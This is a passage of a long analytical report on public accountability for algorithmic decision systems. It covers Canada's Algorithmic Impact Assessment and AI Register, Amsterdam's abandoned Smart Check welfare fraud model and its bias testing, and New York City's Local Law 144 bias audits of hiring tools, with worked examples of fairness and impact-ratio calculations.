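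They found three mismatches, which they call asymmetries. The first, epistemic asymmetry, is in access to the reasons for decisions. The department and its reviewers consider the model transparent, but applicants see only a refusal or a delay and try to work out the criteria from each other's cases. The paper's title comes from a post by someone whose friend had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a stopover of about four hours. An officer refused the friend a transit visa on financial grounds, and the writer wondered how that amount could be too little.

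The second, jurisdictional asymmetry, concerns where applicants come from. The documents describe the process as uniform, but applicants believed that their passport, the visa office or an existing American visa might affect the outcome. The assessment refers to bias testing by gender but has little on nationality or wealth. Some unequal treatment by wealth is built into immigration law, because officers have to judge whether a visitor can pay for the trip and will go home afterwards. Even so, nationality is the most obvious characteristic to test for bias in a visa system.

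The third, which Das and colleagues call temporal-relational asymmetry, concerns waiting. The assessment classes the system's effects as moderate and reversible, but for the people writing on Reddit, a delay could mean a missed wedding or a lost job offer, which a later approval can't reverse. One woman was expecting a baby in November and wanted her parents with her, but the department had already refused them once. Applicants also compared their waits with the official processing time, which one said had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

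The study doesn't show that the model caused any of this. The refusals come from officers, applicants can't tell whether the model handled their case, and long waits have many causes. Applicants who had trouble are also more likely to post on Reddit than those whose visas arrived on time. Das and colleagues treat the posts as accounts of individual experiences and don't claim that the posts represent all applicants.

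Their criticism of the assessment still stands because it is based on what the department left out. The model's main purpose is to change how quickly people get an answer, so waiting times should be central to its impact assessment. Applicants and researchers would learn more from waiting times published by nationality, separately for automatic and officer-handled cases, than from more "yes" answers.

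### Few published assessments

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), which looks at the Canadian government's wider use of AI, cites a count by the Starling Centre at Western University that found publicly available government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. This figure doesn't measure compliance, because the directive doesn't require an assessment for tools that are still in testing, date from before April 2020 or play no part in decisions about clients. A low count is still a problem for a scheme that relies on publication, because outsiders can't tell whether a missing assessment wasn't required or the department ignored the directive.

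The June 2025 amendments were partly meant to tighten the scheme. According to the Government of Canada's summary, they increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable and strengthened testing and monitoring. The questionnaire gained more detailed questions and more space to explain a system's impacts and mitigations, which may reduce the number of bare "yes" answers.

The November 2024 draft would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the system, and to use these records to find and correct faults. This could make monitoring much more useful. If officers overrule a benefits system twice as often for disabled claimants, for instance, the department has a reason to investigate even if the model passed its tests before launch. Before using a system, departments would also have to send the Secretariat a summary of how it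 was fair and effective. The Secretariat would have to monitor compliance and publish an annual summary. But the draft dropped an earlier duty to release the source code of government-owned systems.

Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to the consultancy Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. It is unclear how many did. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing on AI for the minister to use in Parliament, is dated 18 June, six days earlier, but doesn't mention the deadline. After the 2023 amendments, the government had similarly given existing systems until April 2024 to meet new requirements on explanation, bias testing, data governance and peer review.

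### The federal AI Register

In November 2025 the government published its first AI Register, a public list of systems that federal bodies use or are developing. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries, counting answers in the structured fields and coding the descriptions by hand. The entries came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 44% of the systems were in development and 39% in use.

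About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and few were for the public or for both. Many summarise documents, translate, search files or draft text. A translation tool for civil servants normally doesn't decide anything about a client, which helps explain why there are far more register entries than published assessments.

However, a tool for employees can seriously affect other people. The border agency's Fuzzy Search system compares names with several databases and flags travellers and goods that may be high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, the most of any system in the register. The register contains almost no information about what officers do with a flag. The risk to someone whose name resembles one in a database depends on whether officers treat the flag as one clue among many or have to search the traveller.

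Das and colleagues found that the entries described systems' technical abilities and expected time savings much more fully than the people and routines around the systems. Few explained how departments train staff to recognise errors. Some described a system as a pilot or an experiment, but others gave no indication that the system could be wrong, even when it classified or summarised documents. About 24% did not specify what data the system used. Few entries had a completed impact assessment.

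The register also leaves out Chinook, at least under that name. Immigration officers have used this tool since 2018 to condense visa applications into short summaries, and lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals. The immigration department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and does not make decisions. But whether the directive covers it depends more on whether it assists officers' judgement. Chinook also predates April 2020, so the department may have had no duty to assess it unless it has significantly changed the tool since then.

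Das and colleagues argue that the register gives an appearance of accountability because people can see that a system exists but can't use the entry to contest what it does. That description is fair, but it is a little harsh on a first attempt. The government calls the register a "minimum viable product", an early version with basic features, which officials plan to improve after consultation. They assembled it from existing records, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, so some omissions may reflect gaps in those records. The study also analysed only what departments wrote, so it could miss good staff training that a department didn't mention. A simple improvement would be to link every entry to the system's impact assessment or explain why it doesn't need one.

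### The government's case

The directive's stated aim is to reduce risks to clients and the public while making decisions more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable. The government wants departments to use more AI, and argues that rules like these allow it to do so responsibly. In its June 2026 briefing, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives examples of what it hopes to gain. The employment department uses AI to work through a backlog of unemployment benefit recalculations, and the immigration department uses it to speed up routine, low-risk applications. The Secretariat says the government relies on its policy tools to keep this use responsible and on the register to be open about it.

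The Reddit posts show that a delay of several months can do as much harm as a wrong decision. A model that quickly approves simple cases may therefore help even people with complicated cases, if it gives officers more time for those cases. That depends on whether departments keep the officers. Das and colleagues suspect that the benefit goes mostly to applicants whose cases were already easy.

Unlike open questions, a scored questionnaire lets the Secretariat compare a visa system with a benefits system, because every department answers the same questions. It also prevents a department from simply declaring its own project low-risk. Small projects avoid the cost of safeguards meant for large ones. Because the directive is a policy and not an act of Parliament, the government has been able to amend it three times in six years. Anyone can read the questionnaire and reuse it under an open licence.

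The most convincing part of the case is that the assessment is linked to a decision. At Levels III and IV, someone outside the project team can refuse approval. The streaming company's form seems to have lacked such a link.

But the Secretariat both oversees compliance with the directive and leads the strategy for adopting AI, which includes "removing policy and legislative barriers" and encouraging departments to "think AI" in their plans and funding requests. These jobs can conflict, because a body that wants departments to adopt more AI may be slow to criticise those that do so carelessly. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* promises to tell clients when and how the government uses AI, so that they trust the use to be fair and justified. An auditor with access to the test results and no stake in adoption would be better placed than the Secretariat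 to check whether that trust is deserved.

### Sanctions and the five questions

Under the 2023 text, there was no fixed penalty for non-compliance, and the Treasury Board could respond with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and that it considers appropriate. The November 2024 draft left this clause out and relied on the Secretariat to monitor departments and recommend action. Neither text provides for a system to stop automatically if its assessment is missing or out of date.

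| Question | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official whom the department's head names. |
| What must they record? | Answers to 106 questions, which they publish. From Level II, also a peer review and an analysis of effects on different groups. |
| Who decides on the strength of the record? | The department's head at Level III and the Treasury Board at Level IV. At Levels I and II, the assistant deputy minister, under the 2024 draft. |
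| Who checks the record? | The department's own privacy officials before publication, outside experts from Level II, and the Secretariat. |
| What follows if it is missing or wrong? | Whatever the Treasury Board or the Secretariat chooses to do. The directive sets no fixed penalty. |

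## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Canada's directive requires federal departments to test automated systems for bias but lets them choose the fairness measure. Amsterdam made that choice for Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. It measured the model's errors for several groups, corrected the model and tried it on real applicants. In November 2023 the city dropped the project because it could not rule out that the model discriminated.

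Outsiders know a lot about Smart Check because the city let them examine it. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, requested the code and documents in January 2023, and the city supplied them at once. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual applicants' data, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, as far as it knows, this was a first. Most of the figures below come from its technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The reporters had to trust the city's results. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but the reporters saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. They investigated with the Dutch newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review, whose story is also available from the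 Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send a suspicious one to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can still delay money that the applicant needs. Missing an error also does harm, because people who receive too much have to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed more to keep vulnerable people out of debt than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

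The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated. One document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

They also wanted to avoid another scandal. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021.

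### The model and its inputs

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. An application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

The model did not use gender, nationality or age. The designers also tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. Leaving out this information is sensible but can't guarantee equal treatment. For example, if recent immigrants have moved house more often than other applicants, a model that counts addresses can give them higher scores without any information about where they were born. The city therefore still needed data on nationality, gender and age to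 test the results.

The training data was a bigger problem. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the data covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been too quick to suspect one ethnic group, the model could reproduce that bias.

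### Choosing a fairness measure

The city had to decide which errors to equalise. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flags (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
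| Share of blameless applicants whom it wrongly flags (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth, an example of the conflict between fairness measures. The city chose the false positive share because a needless investigation can do real harm and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on the model's efficiency.

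The reasoning is good, but the city's measure can miss differences in how often blameless applicants are flagged. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants gave no cause for investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would be fair by the city's measure. But because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group is blameless, each blameless person in it would have a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% in the Dutch group. The city's measure protects groups from bearing more than their share of wrongful investigations, but someone who filled in the form correctly would probably care more about the false positive rate.

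### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

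The team then ran the same test on the caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city needed this comparison to know whether the model would make matters better or worse.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. In a simplified example, the data has 100 cases from each of two groups. Staff labelled 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western ones investigation-worthy. The team can multiply the cases by these weights:

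| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

Half of each group now counts as worth investigating, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. The figures here are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions.

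In testing, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, as the team had wanted, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also closed. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, took the results as a reason to continue.

But the team had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction made this worse. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

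Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, raised a related objection. Reweighting might help migrants on average and still leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible, because the groups become too small to give meaningful results.

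### Reviewers and welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms, before the EU's own assessment duty for public deployers applied. The model's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes the human checks. One enforcement employee would check whether a flag was justified, another would investigate, and an employee from a different department would decide on the application. Staff would also be trained and instructed not to trust the model too much.

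The Participation Council was the only official body consulted that opposed the Smart Check model. Its members, up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare policy. City staff presented Smart Check to them in late 2021, explaining its purpose, its data and the bias analysis, and met them twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project.

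Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, lists three objections the council raised. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It opposed using so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities (its letter put fraudulent applications at about 3%). It also worried that the city was using algorithms on residents without enough openness or democratic control.

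The team continued the project, but removed age and other variables that might discriminate and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said its members had distrusted the project from the start.

Caseworkers already read every application and would have continued to do so without the model, which weakens the proportionality objection. The objection about democratic control is harder to answer, because even the elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, years after work began and in the month when the pilot was originally due to start.

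Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now present Smart Check as an example of residents giving "valuable input". Residents did improve the list of variables. But the city treated advice against having the model as advice on how to design it, and the Participation Council had no power to overrule the city. The council had already stopped taking part in the project by the time the first bias results came in.

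The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Its decision cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A successor has existed since 2025. Under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the city's executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but can still act against it.

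Formal safeguards may not win recipients over either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in development, which Amsterdam did only until they disagreed.

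### The live pilot

During the pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table shows how the results changed between stages.

| Stage | Nationality | Gender | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often | Wrongly flagged women more often | The baseline |
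| First model, in testing | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more often, non-Western nationals almost twice as often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often | More bias against vulnerable groups than caseworkers |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | Still wrongly flagged men more often | 20% more accurate than caseworkers |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often | More investigations, and hardly any better at finding cases that deserved one |

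The city's final evaluation was more favourable to the model. As summarised by Openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The comparison with caseworkers is weak in both accounts. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not tell what they would have done with the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's version instead describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse's technical account is right, both comparisons set the model's results against caseworkers' earlier work on different applicants.

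The sample was also small for a test of bias. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the model treated men and women alike. The real counts may have given a clearer answer, but with a sample this size, officials could find a worrying difference and still be unable to tell whether the model discriminated.

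### How bias can change direction

Nobody has established why the pattern reversed. The increase in investigations is easier to explain, because the model had learned from cases in which more than half the people deserved investigation. For example, a model might catch 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flag 20% of the others. Among 1,000 cases of which 500 deserve investigation, it would make 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. Among 1,000 ordinary applications of which 70 deserve investigation, it would make 56 correct flags and 186 wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the 0.56 threshold was probably too low for live use, a problem the city could easily have fixed by raising it.

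A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups. One possible cause is that the correction was fixed while the applicants changed. Here is how that could happen, with invented numbers:

1. In testing, the uncorrected model wrongly flags 10% of Dutch applicants and 14% of non-Dutch applicants.
2. Reweighting raises the Dutch figure by two points and lowers the non-Dutch figure by two, so both are 12%. The model passes.
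3. New people apply. Perhaps more Dutch applicants than before have moved house several times. Without the correction, the model would now wrongly flag 12% of both groups.
4. The correction still applies, so the model wrongly flags 14% of Dutch applicants and 10% of non-Dutch applicants. The gap is as large as the original one, in the opposite direction.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the city never corrected for gender. The reweighted model wrongly flagged men more often in testing and women more often in the pilot, so something other than the weights must have changed. The cause may have been a different mix of applicants, or chance.

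The apparent bias against Dutch people may also have come from the staff who judged the flags. A flag counted as wrong when a staff member reviewed the application and saw no need to investigate. If staff were more inclined to find fault with migrants, more of the flags on migrants would look justified, and the model would appear biased against Dutch people. A bias test that relies on staff judgements can't detect prejudice in those judgements.

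For these reasons, a good test result is only provisional evidence of how a model will treat people in live use. A city that runs such a model needs to decide beforehand how large a gap in errors between groups would make it stop using the model. It then needs to keep measuring errors by group, with enough cases to tell a real gap from chance.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. He argued that the model carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Members of the team wanted more time to refine the model, which de Koning estimated would take about 12 months. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman (a member of the city's executive) for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended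 discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024.

On a favourable reading, the controls worked. The team knew before the pilot that it would measure fairness and accuracy. It found problems after fewer than 1,600 applications, and someone with authority over the project acted on them. Other governments have done much worse. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam was willing to give up its project even after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

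Critics argue that years of documentation never settled whether the model should exist. The assessments all covered how to score applicants for risk well, on the assumption that the city would do so. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said the city had not decided what kind of profiling it considered justified, which was "something you cannot put into a checkbox". De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who have a right to welfare but never apply.

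The critics are right about the earlier stages. Groot Wassink's decision shows that a bad result could stop the model, but no step before the pilot required anyone to answer the Participation Council's main objection. The city could have put the question to elected councillors in March 2022, before it had tested the model or exposed any applicant to it. They might still have approved the project, which would at least have given it a mandate.

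Stopping the model did not make the system fair, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city had ended the project because the model could not meet a standard of certainty that caseworkers can't meet either. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

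In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has it. He announced a trial that would add random checks to those that staff start because of a suspicion. The idea is promising because random checks show how often errors occur among people nobody suspected, which neither the caseworkers' records nor Smart Check's training data could reveal.

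### Smart Check and the five questions

| Question | Smart Check |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The city's welfare department, which built and tested the model. |
| What must they record? | The model's inputs, the fairness measure, errors by group, assessments of privacy and human rights, and a public register entry. |
| Who decides on the strength of the record? | The alderman for social affairs, whose decision the city council later supported. |
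| Who checks the record? | The data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and Deloitte before the pilot, and journalists afterwards. The Participation Council could only advise. |
| What follows if it is missing or wrong? | The alderman can stop the project, as he did over the pilot results. An inaccurate register entry seems to have no consequences. In September 2025 the entry still described the model as fairer and more accurate than staff, though it also marked it "out of use". |

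## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain kinds of software to decide whom to hire or promote. Each year they must get a bias audit, an independent calculation of how a tool's results differ by sex and race, and publish a summary. The law prescribes the measure but does not require employers to act on the result, whereas Amsterdam's officials chose their own fairness measure and stopped their project when they could not trust the results. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

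The City Council passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, postponed the start twice while writing the detailed rules, and the law took effect in July 2023.

### Which tools count

The law covers an "automated employment decision tool", which uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the DCWP's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

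Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on experience and 30% on an interview, so it needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't need one, although a low score can still lead it to reject someone. Few hiring managers work with exact weights, which leaves employers a lot of room to decide that the law does not apply to them. Job applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

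This wording was controversial from the start. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups wanted the DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" criterion because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the DCWP did. Some limit makes sense, since an employer that gives a score almost no weight shouldn't have to pay for an audit. But a test based on what happens to applicants, such as whether a low score can keep someone from getting an interview, would have been harder for employers to avoid.

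### Duties and penalties

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results clearly and conspicuously in the jobs section of its website, with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The law places no duties on the companies that make the software, mainly because most are outside the city's jurisdiction.

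The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process. As Wright and colleagues explain, the employer can refuse unless another law obliges it to agree, for example because the applicant has a disability. Otherwise, an applicant who objects to the software may be able to avoid it only by not applying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the provision by calling it a right to "opt out".

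Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which assumes one $1,500 violation every day. If each applicant counted as a separate violation, a large employer could owe far more.

The law does not require any particular audit result, so an employer whose tool selects Black applicants half as often as white applicants can publish that result and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own discrimination law. The legislators relied on publicity to reduce bias. They expected job seekers to avoid employers with biased tools, employers to want to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and vendors to compete to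 sell fairer software.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

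| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |

The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, one tool can have 23 ratios (2 + 7 + 14). The ratios for combinations can reveal the kind of discrimination against Black women alleged in the General Motors lawsuit. The audit does not cover age or disability.

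The impact ratio is a form of demographic parity. It compares only selection rates, so a tool that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a serious disparity, because few employers interview half of their applicants. In a hypothetical example, 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 14 men and six women. The ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.43, and the law doesn't require the auditor to calculate it.

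### The four-fifths rule

People usually judge an impact ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from the federal agencies' 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example have a ratio of 0.8, exactly at the threshold. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, their ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

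The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a low ratio can try to show that its selection method is relevant to the job, and one with a high ratio can still lose a discrimination case.

Chance has a large effect on the ratios of small groups. Suppose half the applicants in the most selected group advance, and the tool gives each of 12 applicants from another group the same chance. About one time in five, four or fewer of the 12 will still advance, for a ratio of 0.67 or less. Partly for this reason, the city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 500 applicants, the 12 would make up 2.4%, so the auditor would have to include them.

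The exemption keeps some meaningless numbers out of the summaries, but it leaves the smallest groups with the least protection. In the first reports that Wright and colleagues examined, employers had omitted 20% of the ratios under it, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

### Results of 116 audits

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the results. It covers every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, as one report can cover several tools or jobs. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the findings.

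Just finding the audits took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than from comparing men and women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The other 59% showed no such clear pattern.

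An audit can include up to 23 ratios, and a single low one is enough to count a tool in the 53%. Some low ratios will be due to chance, so the figure does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios in 13 early reports and found only nine out of 386 below 0.8.

Some auditors also departed from the law's definition of the ratio, which compares each group with the most selected group and so cannot exceed 1. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1 because the auditor had not used the most selected group for comparison. This can make a tool look fairer. For example, if a small group has a selection rate of 60%, men have 50% and women have 40%, the women's ratio is 0.67 if the auditor compares them with the small group, but 0.8 if the auditor compares them with men.

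Many reports also lacked basic facts. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires this date. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the employer used it for. They found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, which suggests that some employers skipped the yearly audit, stopped using the tool or put the new report somewhere else.

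### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the others. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, but the law does not require them to estimate how including those people might have changed the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If x applicants are of unknown sex and all of them might be women, the women's selection rate lies between two bounds:

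lowest rate = women selected ÷ (women who applied + x)

highest rate = (women selected + x) ÷ (women who applied + x)

Suppose another 30 people of unknown sex had applied in the earlier example. The table shows the women's ratio under different assumptions, with the men's selection rate fixed at 50%.

| Assumption about the 30 people | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
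| All are women, and none advanced | 40 ÷ 130 = 30.8% | 0.62 |
| Half are women, and none of those advanced | 40 ÷ 115 = 34.8% | 0.70 |
| The auditor leaves them out | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| Half are women, and all of those advanced | 55 ÷ 115 = 47.8% | 0.96 |
| All are women, and all advanced | 70 ÷ 130 = 53.8% | 1.08 |

The last ratio is above 1 because women would then be the most selected group. Under the law's definition, their ratio would be 1 and the men's 0.93.

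Gerchick and colleagues applied the first assumption to the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They also tried a milder assumption, that the people with missing information had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else. (In the example, half of the 30 would be women.) The share that could be below 0.8 then fell to 28%.

The calculation shows that many reassuring ratios are too uncertain to rule out a problem, but neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools fail the four-fifths rule. The researchers thought it unlikely that all the people with missing information belonged to one group. The milder assumption is also doubtful, since some groups may be more reluctant than others to state their race. Even the 28% depends on a worst case in which the tool rejected everyone from the group whose information was missing.

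Employers could easily reduce this uncertainty because they know how many of the 30 applicants the tool advanced, even if they don't know the applicants' sex. If the tool advanced 12 of them and all 30 were women, the women's selection rate would be 52 out of 130, or 40%, and the ratio would still be 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate for people whose information is missing, along with a range for each ratio.

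### Test data and pooled data

Auditors normally use historical data, meaning results from employers' real use of a tool. If there is too little for a statistically meaningful audit, they may use test data instead. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the source in the remaining 9%.

In some audits, the auditor created test data by generating applicants' scores with a Python random-number function. Random scores give every group about the same result, whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data led to identical selection rates for every group. An employer could publish such an audit without learning anything about its own hiring.

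Historical data has a different weakness, because auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Here is how a large employer's results could hide a small one's, with invented numbers:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 475 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

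Both employers could publish the pooled ratio of 0.95. Employer B's applicants could not then know that the tool advances women there half as often as men, perhaps because Employer B uses a higher cut-off.

Pooling data helps small employers, which may not have enough applicants for a reliable calculation of their own, and a combined audit is also cheaper. But Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some results. A sensible rule would let employers pool data but require each one with enough applicants to publish its own ratios too.

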